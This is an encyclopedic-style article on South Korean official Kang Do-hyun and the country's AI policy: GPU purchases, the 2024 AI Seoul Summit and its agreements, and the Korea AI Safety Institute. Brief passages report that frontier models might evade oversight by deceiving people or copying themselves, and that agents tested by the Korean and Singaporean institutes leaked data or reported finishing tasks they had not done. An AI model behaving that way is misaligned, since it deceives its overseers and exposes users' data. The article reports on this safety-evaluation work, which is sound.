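# Kang Do-hyun on the AI Seoul Summit, AI safety institutes and South Korea's AI Basic Act

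## Kang's career and the plan to make South Korea a top-three AI power

Kang Do-hyun is a South Korean career official who served as Second Vice Minister of Science and ICT from February 2024 until he retired on 30 June 2025. The Second Vice Minister is the ministry's deputy head for information technology, telecommunications and artificial intelligence (AI). While Kang held the post, South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, opened an AI safety institute and passed the AI Basic Act, a general law on AI. In interviews and briefings, he explained what the government wanted from AI and how much regulation it would accept.

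The ministry has worked under Kang's successor, Ryu Jemyung, since July 2025. Under Ryu, it brought the AI Basic Act into force in January 2026 and started building a national computing centre.

### Career

Kang passed the civil service's administrative examination in 1994 and joined the Ministry of Information and Communication in its first intake of officials. He later worked at the Korea Communications Commission, the Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning, and then the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Asia Business Daily reported in *Kang Dohyun Steps Down as 2nd Vice Minister of Science and ICT* that at his retirement ceremony he urged younger staff to work "with the same spirit we had thirty years ago", when he and his colleagues hoped to change the world through the internet.

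Most of his posts were in information technology policy. He ran the software policy division in the mid-2010s and also served as postmaster general for the Jeonnam region. Between 2019 and 2022 he was director general for two of the ministry's digital portfolios in turn, including AI policy, so he was working on AI well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In March 2022 the ministry sent him to President-elect Yoon Suk-yeol's transition team to help set goals for information and communications technology (ICT). Lim, in *Transition Team Belatedly Dispatches 'ICT Expert' Kang Dohyun*, described him as a specialist in promoting the industry. In August 2022 he became head of the Office of ICT Policy, where his duties covered AI, software, data and AI semiconductors, according to the OECD's speaker profile, *Dohyun Kang*.

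Kang joined the law firm Shin & Kim as a senior adviser later in 2025. He advises on AI, digital platforms and communications services, the fields his former office oversees. Shin & Kim's *Dohyun Kang* lists completed doctoral coursework at Seoul National University and a master's degree in engineering from the University of Colorado, while the OECD profile lists a master's in law from Colorado State University and a doctorate.

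### What a Second Vice Minister decides

The ministry has two vice ministers, and a third official of the same rank runs its Science and Technology Innovation Headquarters. All three took their oaths on 26 February 2024, and their speeches that day show how they divided the work. First Vice Minister Lee Chang-yoon talked about basic research and scientific talent, and Ryu Kwang-jun of the Innovation Headquarters talked about the research budget. Kang talked about AI, competition in the telecoms market, radio spectrum, satellite communications and cybersecurity, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Lee Chang-yoon 1st Vice Minister, Kang Do-hyun 2nd Vice Minister*.

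Much of his job was negotiation. At a briefing on 2 April 2024, he discussed the pending approval of the satellite operator Starlink and an agreement with the Korea Communications Commission to jointly lobby the National Assembly to repeal a law on handset sales. He also hoped that the Assembly would pass the AI Basic Act that year, but the opposition parties then won a landslide in the April election and the government could not pass a bill alone.

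National strategy was also decided above Kang's level. The minister presented it, and the president chaired the committee that settled it. In *South Korea's vice ICT minister talks AI with MLex* (Yoo, 2024), a July 2024 interview for a news service on regulation, Kang said he expected the presidential committee to make decisions after review and coordination, while existing agencies continued their own work. His influence came from preparing policy, running programmes and explaining both in public. Others often made the decisions behind the plans he attributes to "the government".

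### The AI G3 goal and the bodies behind it

"AI G3" is the South Korean government's name for its goal of becoming one of the world's three leading AI powers. Kang adopted the phrase on his first day, when he promised to make 2024 "a fateful year that opens the era of AI and digital G3" (translation from The Asia Business Daily, *New 2nd Vice Minister of MSIT Inspects Cybersecurity System*). He also gave an economic reason for the goal, saying that South Korea would gain more than 300 trillion won a year if it applied generative AI successfully.

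The ministry soon supported the goal with a similar figure. Working with the consultancy Bain & Company, it estimated that AI would have an annual effect of 310 trillion won if it spread successfully across the whole economy. About 126 trillion would come from sales of new AI products and about 187 trillion from cost savings, for example through automation. The estimate supports using AI more than it supports becoming a top-three developer, since a Korean company might save much of the same money with a foreign model.

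Minister Lee Jong-ho presented these plans on 4 April 2024 at the launch of a public-private AI strategy council, which he co-chaired with Yeom Jae-ho, the president of Taejae University. As The Asia Business Daily reported in *Launch of Public-Private-Academic Joint 'AI Strategy Supreme Threat Council'*, the council's 32 members were the two chairs, 23 private experts and seven senior officials. The heads of Naver, Kakao, KT and SK Telecom and the president of Samsung's chip division attended the launch. The council was to propose policies and advise on them, and the government promised to write action plans based on its discussions. The ministry also announced 710.2 billion won of spending on 69 projects in 2024, with the largest share for bringing AI into workplaces.

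President Yoon wanted a body with more authority. In April he announced a committee under his own supervision, and in July Kang said it would probably form within the month. Yoon finally opened the National AI Committee, whose official English name was the Presidential Committee on AI, on 26 September, in the Seoul hotel where the program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yoon chaired it and Yeom became vice chairman. According to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, in *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024), its members included thirty people from the private sector and ten at ministerial level.

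The ten ministerial members mattered because AI policy involved several ministries. On taking office, Kang had complained that South Korean organisations divide work by specialism while problems on the ground arrive together, and he wanted to break down barriers between ministries. The committee, chaired by the president, could order the changes that a vice minister could only argue for. At its first meeting, Yoo Sang-im, who had succeeded Lee as minister, outlined the national AI strategy, and Yoon announced a National AI Computing Center to be built jointly by public and private investors. In September 2025, after Kang had left, the government reorganised the committee as the National AI Strategy Committee.

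### Chips, electricity and Kang's case for Korea

Kang argued that South Korea could reach the top three because it already had the parts of an AI industry. In the July 2024 interview he listed manufacturers of advanced semiconductors, Korean developers of AI software, varied industries that could use the technology and a population quick to adopt it. Few countries have both large chip makers and companies training their own models. The ministry listed Naver, Kakao, LG Electronics, SK Telecom and KT among the Korean firms that had built models or were building them.

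His claim for those models was fairly modest. He said that South Korea was one of the few countries beyond the two largest economies to have had some success with its own models, referring to small language models for particular tasks. These need less computing power than the largest general-purpose models. Success with them is evidence of a working industry, but it does not show whether Korean companies could compete with the leading American and Chinese laboratories.

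Kang's more distinctive argument was that AI systems consume too much power every time they run. "The current AI ecosystem is not sustainable," he said at the April 2024 briefing, which The Asia Business Daily covered in *We will elevate South Korea's international status in the AI field*. By July he was describing three technical problems: algorithms had grown too heavy to keep developing at their recent pace, semiconductor designs would soon reach their limits, and training and using models took too much electricity.

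Kang saw an opening for Korean companies in these limits. AI systems mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. A GPU has to fetch data from separate memory chips and send results back, which takes time and energy. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, two of the world's main memory makers, were developing chips that process data inside the memory itself, which would avoid much of this transfer. If buyers came to care more about power consumption, South Korea's strength in memory would give it a better starting position in these chips than it had in GPUs, where the American company Nvidia led. In April, Kang said only that Korean companies "can keep up" in the new chips.

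The argument depended on products still in development. Korean developers needed computing power at once, and for that the government went to Nvidia.

### DeepSeek and the 30,000-GPU plan

The shortage became a political issue in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that performed about as well as ChatGPT at a far lower reported cost. DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs, a scaled-down version of the standard H100. In February, the ministry called Korean developers to a meeting in Seoul to discuss the news, and Kang spoke there.

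One reading of DeepSeek's result was that a country could do well with modest hardware. Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG AI Research, told the meeting that LG's Exaone 3.5 32B model had cost 7 billion won (about $4.8 million) to develop, less than the $6 million reported for V3. Ha Jung-woo of Naver Cloud had disputed that reading at the National Assembly that week, saying that the $6 million covered only the successful run and that many failures had probably come before it. He put the price of 20,000 H100s at about 1 trillion won and called for national investment.

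Kang's response was closer to Ha's. He said the government would speed up the national computing centre, and South Korea could succeed if the state and companies built an AI ecosystem together. The figures in The Korea Times' *Calls grow for stronger AI infrastructure in Korea amid rise of DeepSeek* show why this was urgent. A ministry survey for 2023 found 1,961 H100 processors in the whole country, while Microsoft alone bought 485,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation in 2024. Two days before the meeting, the government had announced a plan to buy 30,000 advanced GPUs by 2026, including 15,000 in 2025, more than seven times the 2023 count of H100s.

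The number of GPUs planned for 2025 soon shrank. On 17 February, Finance Minister Choi Sang-mok chaired a special committee on computing infrastructure, which Kang attended as a member. Choi promised 10,000 GPUs that year and about 8,000 more in a new supercomputer for researchers in the first half of 2026, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Government to Expand AI Computing with 18,000 GPUs*.

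### Where the plans stand in late 2026

The government has bought GPUs on roughly the scale Choi promised. In 2025 the ministry bought 13,000 for 1.5 trillion won, according to the Electronic Times reporter 최 (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*. In June 2026, a year after Kang's retirement, it chose three companies to install another 9,704 for 2.08 trillion won. The price per GPU rose from 115 million won to about 214 million. The ministry attributed the higher building costs to more expensive memory and storage. The new order also includes 2,016 of Nvidia's newest Vera Rubin chips.

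The two rounds total about 22,700 GPUs, short of the 30,000 announced in February 2025 unless the 8,000 for the supercomputer are counted. Ryu told the National Assembly's budget committee on 9 November 2026 that the 2026 chips were under contract and should enter service before the end of the year, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *韩国科技副部长：黄仁勋事件不会影响英伟达GPU交付* (2026).

South Korea has found it easier to buy GPUs than to use them. Ryu said that 10,000 GPUs from the 2025 supplementary budget had arrived and were in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). But Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*, citing the news agency Newsis, reports that only 51.8% of 10,104 such GPUs were in use as of September. The government had allocated them to 215 projects in industry, universities, research institutes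 and national programmes. The idle chips suggest that the number of GPUs bought is a poor measure of progress towards the top three, though they do not prove that Kang misjudged the shortage, since projects can be slow to start.

A much larger supply agreement also came after his time. In October 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to deploy up to 260,000 GPUs in South Korea, about 50,000 for the government and the rest for companies. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, Ryu called an emergency meeting. Nvidia's Korean office assured the ministry that the commitments came from the company rather than from Huang personally, 안 (2026) reported for iNews24 in *과기정통부, 2차관 주재 긴급 점검회의⋯"GPU 공급 차질 無"*. Bae, who had defended LG's low-cost model at the DeepSeek meeting and was now science minister, repeated the assurance in public. Nam (2026) reported in *Gov't says Nvidia's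 Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* that the government expected the rest of its share by early 2027, but that industry observers thought some of the promises might have depended on Huang's word.

The National AI Computing Center has moved more slowly. The special committee was reviewing a call for bidders in February 2025, and Choi hoped to start some services early with that year's GPUs. The successful tender ran from 8 September to 21 October 2025, after Kang's departure, and drew one bid, from a consortium led by Samsung SDS. The public-private company that will run the centre opened in June 2026, and builders broke ground at Haenam, in the south-west, on 3 August, as 안 (2026) reported in *해남서 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공⋯AI고속도로 구축 본격화*.

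The project will cost 2.4065 trillion won. Its backers plan to have 15,000 GPUs by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030, with power capacity starting at 40 megawatts and later doubling, according to 한 (2026), in *해남 솔라시도, 대한민국 ‘AI 수도’ 첫발…국가AI컴퓨팅센터 전격 착공*. Some computing services should begin in 2027 from an existing Samsung SDS data centre. The Haenam site will also have a research area where Korean chip designers can test prototypes, and the ministry intends to help bring those that perform well into commercial service.

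## The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024

South Korea also pursued its top-three goal through diplomacy. On 21 and 22 May 2024, three months into Kang's term, it co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit with the United Kingdom. The day before the summit opened, the president's science secretary, Park Sang-wook, told reporters that leadership on AI norms would lay the foundation for joining the top three, according to Daum's *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*.

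### Preparation

The UK had held the first such meeting at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments agreed to work together on the safety of the most advanced AI. *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes modest early plans for the sequel, a "mini virtual summit" six months later to review interim progress. At Bletchley, MSIT's delegation argued for minimal regulation, and Minister Lee Jong-ho promoted low-power AI chips. Both positions predate Kang's appointment.

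Kang's predecessor, Park Yoon-kyu, began the detailed preparations. On 16 February 2024, ten days before Kang took his oath, Park met more than 20 experts at the first meeting of an AI Global Norm Advisory Group. They discussed how to evaluate AI safety, what companies should do and how to handle AI's electricity use, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Advisory Group Leading Global AI Norms*. The ministry wanted Korean industry and academia to influence the agenda, and planned to consult the group regularly while negotiating with the UK.

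At his April briefing, Kang said the ministry was consulting the UK weekly. According to The Asia Business Daily, he called the summit "a very important event and an opportunity to raise our status" and wanted South Korea to "go beyond participation and take a central role" in international talks on AI's side effects. His remarks indicate that the ministry was involved in the negotiations, but not how much of the bargaining he did himself. On 20 May, the day before the summit, Park Sang-wook said the participating countries were still discussing the wording of the leaders' declaration.

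### The two days

President Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired the leaders' session by video on the evening of 21 May. They invited the G7 countries, Singapore, Australia, international organisations and AI companies, but not China. A presidential official said the hosts had discussed invitations mainly with those who had attended the equivalent session at Bletchley, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*.

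Ministers met in person the next afternoon at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul. Lee and the UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, co-chaired this session, and China took part. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) divides the programme into two parts. In the first, ministers discussed national AI safety institutes and an interim scientific report on AI risk. The second covered sustainability and resilience, including energy use, jobs, misinformation and bias.

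The AI Global Forum ran all day at the same site on 22 May and brought together officials, companies, academics and civil society. Accounts of who organised it differ. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Seoul Summit*, credits the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul said in *Opening Remarks AI Global Forum* (2024) that his side had designed the sessions. In April, the presidential office had named only the South Korean government as host, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea-UK Joint 'AI Seoul Summit' to be Held*. The science ministry had a large part in the programme, as Lee announced a company pledge at the opening and Kang gave a keynote speech.

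### Kang's speech and the digital rights charter

Kang spoke in the forum's first expert session, on digital rights. He presented South Korea's September 2023 digital rights charter as a proposal for how digital society should work in the age of AI. The government had followed the charter with 20 policy tasks the day before his speech. He also mentioned joint work with the OECD and called for more international cooperation, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Global AI Experts Unite*. Kang was presenting policy that others had launched, as Park Yoon-kyu had unveiled the charter and Lee had taken the 20 tasks to the cabinet.

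The charter, usually called the Digital Bill of Rights in English, has a preamble, six chapters and 28 articles. The first chapter sets out five principles: freedom and rights, fair access and equal opportunity, safety and trust, innovation, and human welfare. The other chapters turn these into rights for citizens and responsibilities for the state, companies and individuals. Digital Watch's *South Korea’s Digital Bill of Right* summarises each article. The rights include controlling one's personal data, requesting a non-digital alternative to a public service, and resting away from digital connections. The charter also calls for preventing risks and giving people information about them that they can understand. It says government regulation should respect private autonomy and keep up with technology.

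It is a statement of principles rather than a law. When Park presented it, the ministry promised to follow it with legislation, including an AI act, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Announces 'Digital Bill of Rights'*.

The government's next step was the 20 tasks, which it designed to settle 52 issues. It gave priority to eight tasks. It planned to require watermarks on AI-generated content to help counter deepfakes, give telemedicine a permanent legal basis, and protect workers who ignore messages outside working hours (The Korea Times, *Korea to establish AI copyright system by year-end*, 2024). The ministry could not deliver all of this alone, because a working group under the culture ministry was handling the copyright reform, which the government promised by the end of 2024, and telemedicine needed an amendment to the Medical Service Act (The Asia Business Daily, *Government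 to Establish AI Copyright Norms*).

Industry speakers at Kang's session welcomed the charter. Lee Sung-woong of Amazon Web Services Korea compared it to a guardrail for responsible AI development. Cho Jun-hee, who chaired the Korea Software Industry Association, praised its values but wanted flexible laws that balanced innovation with safety.

### What the governments agreed

Governments signed three documents in Seoul and companies signed two.

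| Document | Signatories | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | 10 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 21 May | The same 10 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | 27 countries and the EU | Aim to propose risk thresholds before the next summit, in France |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | 16 companies, and four more later | Publish a safety framework by the summit in France |
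| Seoul AI Business Pledge, 22 May | 14 companies, and one more later | None |

In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". They supported risk-based rules that would work across borders and supported creating or expanding AI safety institutes, but they did not promise to pass any law.

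The annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), describes how those institutes might cooperate. The leaders wrote that their steps "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring safety incidents and building tests together, so no government has to take any particular step. They also stated an ambition to form an international network.

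The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was more specific about how frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, could pose severe risks. A model might give meaningful help to a non-state group seeking chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the levels at which such risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. They aimed to develop "proposals for consideration" before the summit in France, but did not promise to adopt limits.

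The rest of the statement covers innovation and inclusivity. Ministers agreed to help small companies and universities get access to AI resources, and to promote AI education and linguistic diversity. They also encouraged companies to use low-power AI chips, which Lee had promoted at Bletchley and Kang saw as an opportunity for Korean manufacturers.

Reports differed on how many countries signed the Ministerial Statement and which ones. The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors* said 28 countries joined, which fits the text only if the EU counts as a country. It also reported only 21 delegations at the session, so some signatories apparently did not attend. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* said that Chinese representatives had signed. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe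 AI risks* confirms that China attended but does not include it in the official list of signatories.

### What the companies pledged

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the stricter of the two company documents. The British and South Korean governments announced them on the first day, with signatories from the United States, China, Europe, the Middle East and South Korea. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company will assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It will then set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it will keep its models below them. If no safeguard can keep a model below the thresholds, the company will not develop or release it.

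Companies therefore promised to halt if they reach a limit, but each company sets its own limit. They agreed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. They may change their approach later if they publicly explain why.

Lee announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge at the forum and called it "a voluntary commitment", according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024). The pledge is broader and looser than the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Its full text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), covers safety research, internal risk management and work on watermarks, but also continued investment in AI, support for start-ups and services for vulnerable people. It sets no thresholds and no condition under which a company must stop. Cisco joined in August 2024.

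Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Naver and Samsung Electronics, signed both the Frontier Commitments and the Business Pledge. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao signed only the Business Pledge, so most of the Korean companies at the summit accepted only the weaker obligations.

### The wider agenda and its critics

The advisory group had been preparing for a second "AI Safety Summit". By the time the hosts announced the dates, they were calling it the AI Seoul Summit and had added innovation and inclusivity to safety as its goals. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy national security adviser, said participants would discuss AI's benefits as well as its risks "in a balanced manner" (Nam, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*).

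Yoon gave fuller reasons in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). He argued that innovation would bring economic growth and help with problems such as climate change, and that AI could keep advancing sustainably only if people shared in it regardless of income or country. Safety, innovation and fair access were already principles of South Korea's digital rights charter. The wider agenda also suited the government, which wanted to promote the country's AI industry.

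Critics said the extra topics diluted Bletchley's focus on the safety of advanced models, which few other international bodies shared, though many discussed AI in general. CSIS thought the criticism had some merit and noted that attendance and news coverage had fallen. But a small, partly virtual meeting was always likely to attract less attention, and CSIS still considered the agreement to link safety institutes a substantive result.

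The texts give the critics less support. At Bletchley, countries agreed to identify shared risks but did not describe them in detail, as Nam noted. In Seoul, ministers named specific dangers and agreed to work on thresholds, so the safety provisions became more precise even as the agenda grew. Loss of focus was perhaps a greater danger for the summit series as a whole. French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at their summit.

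The objection that nothing was binding is harder to answer. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada pointed to the lack of clear regulatory targets and of criteria for assessing safety. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three had yet to give the UK's institute that access. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British technology department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoon and Sunak's approach depended on publicity rather than penalties. They had written before the summit that they would ask companies to do more to show how they assess risk, and that global standards could prevent "a race to the bottom".

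### Which promises were kept

The governments carried out their clearest institutional plans within six months. The international network of safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and South Korea opened its own institute the same month.

The companies' record is mixed. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. By then, twenty companies had signed the Frontier Commitments. The count came ten months after the deadline, so it may include companies that published late.

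METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices but had not published a framework for severe risks. Ten of the original sixteen signatories, including most of the leading American developers, had therefore done what they promised.

Publishing a framework is only the first part of the commitment, because a company can later change the limits it set. Anthropic's policy dates from September 2023, before the summit, and had reached version 3.4 by 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. The Frontier Commitments permit such revisions, so anyone checking whether a company has kept its commitment must compare successive versions of its framework as well as examine its conduct.

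Of the two Korean signatories, Naver published a frontier safety policy, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, which METR does not count as a full frontier policy. There is no similar way to check whether LG, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao kept to the Business Pledge, since it set no deadline and did not require companies to report on their progress.

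## The Korea AI Safety Institute and international cooperation

The Korea AI Safety Institute opened six months after the Seoul summit. It tests AI systems, studies their risks and works with similar bodies abroad. Some translated articles call it the AI Safety Research Institute. Kang announced its timetable in July 2024, but press accounts contain little else about his role in it.

### From pledge to opening

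President Yoon first announced the institute on 21 May 2024, in his opening remarks to the summit. AI safety was already one of nine tasks in a technology initiative that the government had unveiled in April. A presidential official said the government was still discussing where to put the institute and how to fund it, according to *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year* in Asia Economy (also called The Asia Business Daily). Officials wanted a national research institution that would cooperate with companies such as Samsung, SK and Naver.

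The next day, science minister Lee Jong-ho told reporters that the institute would open at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body under the science ministry, as reported in Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). Using ETRI probably helped the government open the institute quickly, before any law provided for it. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act later gave the institute a legal basis.

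In July, Kang told Yoo that the government aimed to establish the institute by the end of the year. He linked this plan to the leaders' agreement in Seoul to connect their countries' institutes. Yoon and Lee had already announced the main decisions, so Kang was confirming an existing plan. He oversaw AI policy and may well have worked on the preparations, but the press accounts do not credit him with choosing ETRI, setting the budget or selecting the director.

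The institute opened in Pangyo, just south of Seoul, on 27 November 2024. Asia Economy's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* lists among the guests Ryu Kwang-jun of the ministry's Innovation Headquarters, Yeom Jae-ho of the National AI Committee and the president's AI secretary. The article does not mention Kang. He may have attended, but the article provides no evidence that he had a role in the launch.

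### Tasks and partners

The Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) has three offices. One evaluates AI systems, another studies policy and manages outside cooperation, and the third, a research laboratory, develops safety technology. Their work covers technical failures such as errors and bias, deliberate misuse such as hacking and deepfakes, and loss of human control over AI.

The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, is an information security professor at Seoul Women's University. At the opening, he said the institute would support Korean companies by reducing risks that hold back their competitiveness, "rather than working as a regulatory body", according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches*. He had already asked European officials how Korean companies that complied with Korean AI law might be exempted from rules in the European market.

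Twenty-four companies, universities and research bodies signed a cooperation agreement with the institute the same day. This consortium included Naver, KT, Kakao, Seoul National University and the science university KAIST. Its members planned to develop and test safety frameworks, study international rules and cooperate on technology.

In January 2025, Kim said the institute's first project would be to build a risk management system with LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao to find and reduce hidden dangers in AI. In Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*, he compared himself to a Sherpa who would help companies overcome the barriers to offering AI services abroad.

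### Can one body support companies and assess them?

There is a practical case for combining the two roles. The institute cannot force developers to hand over their models, so it needs companies to cooperate. Kim told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that companies do not invite an institute in just because it wants to test their products. He hoped that foreign authorities would accept Korean results so that companies would not have to repeat similar tests in each country. Companies would benefit only if those authorities trusted the tests, so helping exporters can give the institute a reason to test rigorously.

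But a tester that depends on its partners' goodwill also has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. The institute kept its results private for more than a year. In January 2025, Kim defended confidentiality by pointing out that institutions used different criteria and tools. In May 2026, the institute published the names of 42 Korean and foreign models that it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026, along with the types of test but not the scores.

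People in the industry suspected that the institute was also cautious because it was reluctant to expose the gap between Korean models and those of the large foreign companies, 이 (2026) reported in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. They offered no direct evidence, but the conflict of interest is real. The science ministry oversees ETRI and also runs a programme to develop Korean foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. The institute evaluated the safety of that programme's models, so a poor result could embarrass the ministry as well as a company.

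The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, offers a useful standard for independence. It covers outside evaluators working within leading AI companies, but its tests apply more widely. Under these tests, companies should not own or govern their evaluators, pay them according to their findings or have other significant business with them. Evaluators should control what they publish and be open about their methods and results. The Korean institute meets the ownership condition because it belongs to a state body, but it is weaker on control of publication.

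The institute has become more open since June 2026, when it published a report with its Singaporean counterpart. The two had tested whether AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by using other software, leak sensitive data. Some leaked data while following ordinary instructions, because they misjudged what they could look up or pass on. Agents that were good at completing tasks did not always handle data safely. Other agents reported finishing a task without running the necessary tool. The report gave detailed figures but identified the models only by letters.

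Kim now plans to publish future results as fully as possible unless the company refuses, but a company with a bad result has the strongest reason to refuse. The institute can help developers find faults before release, which is in the developers' own interest, but it is less able to reassure the public while the companies it tests can withhold the results.

Its findings are also not binding. Kim told ZDNet Korea that the institute does not license products or stop releases. It provides evidence, and companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict dangerous functions.

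### The International Network of AI Safety Institutes

The institute had international partners before it opened. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, had announced a network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The network first met in San Francisco the week before the Pangyo ceremony, and Kim attended for South Korea. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the UK and the United States, which became the first chair.

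Members agreed to cooperate on research, testing methods and interpreting results, and to share information. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from the US standards agency NIST, lists three priorities for the first meeting: AI-generated content, testing foundation models and risk assessment. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years for research into detecting AI-generated content and limiting its harms.

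The network had also completed a joint testing trial, in which experts from the US, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model for academic knowledge, certain kinds of false answer and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results, so two countries might reach different conclusions about the same model without either making an obvious mistake.

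South Korea's early work with Japan and Singapore was about language. Kim said at the opening that the three would study why AI gives different answers to the same question in different languages and cultural settings. He worried that a chatbot whose biases changed with the language of the question could cause international disputes.

Several network members, including South Korea, carried out a larger test of this kind, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK. They used two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and translated prompts into ten languages. This produced 6,000 new prompts, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* (2025). The testers could then see whether, for example, a model responded differently to the same prompt in English and Japanese.

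The work is directly useful in South Korea because, Kim says, a model's safety results can differ between English and Korean, so a good score abroad does not show that a model is safe for Korean users. Cooperation with Japan has continued, and the two countries' institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026). The Korean team presented its work on multimodal red-teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses in models that handle images or sound as well as text.

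### After the United States changed course

The network lost its original American leadership in 2025. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

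A South Korean official played down the effect of the US move on the other institutes (MLex, *US move won't affect global AI safety institute network*). In October, Kim said that cooperation remained strong despite the American changes. But he also told Yoo (2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*) that the leading institutes were turning from hypothetical threats posed by foundation models to malicious uses of AI.

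That December, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, linked the new name to a change in priorities. The UK became coordinator. All ten founding members remained, including the United States, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The official had correctly predicted the network's membership but not its leadership or focus.

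It now works mainly on how to test AI well. In early 2026, members agreed that evaluators should state their aims, explain their methods and consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members had not settled how much information to share or how to test complete AI systems as well as the models inside them.

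The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice. It advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. The members plan to focus next on AI agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide could reduce the inconsistencies that appeared in the 2024 trial, but it does not require companies to submit models for testing.

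### The Korean institute in 2026

South Korea's institute joined this work with few staff. It opened with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to grow to about 30, while its British counterpart already had about 130, Asia Economy reported. Kim expected much more money for 2026. Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party lawmaker, obtained that year's budget and staffing figures from the ministry and the institute. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) reported that the evaluation office had seven staff, only six of whom tested models.

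| Country | 2026 budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 8.9 billion won | 6 technical evaluators |
| United States | About 23.2 billion won | 34, with plans for 80 |
| Japan | More than 80 billion won | 31, rising to 60 in 2026 |
| United Kingdom | About 121.6 billion won | About 200, including more than 100 technical staff |

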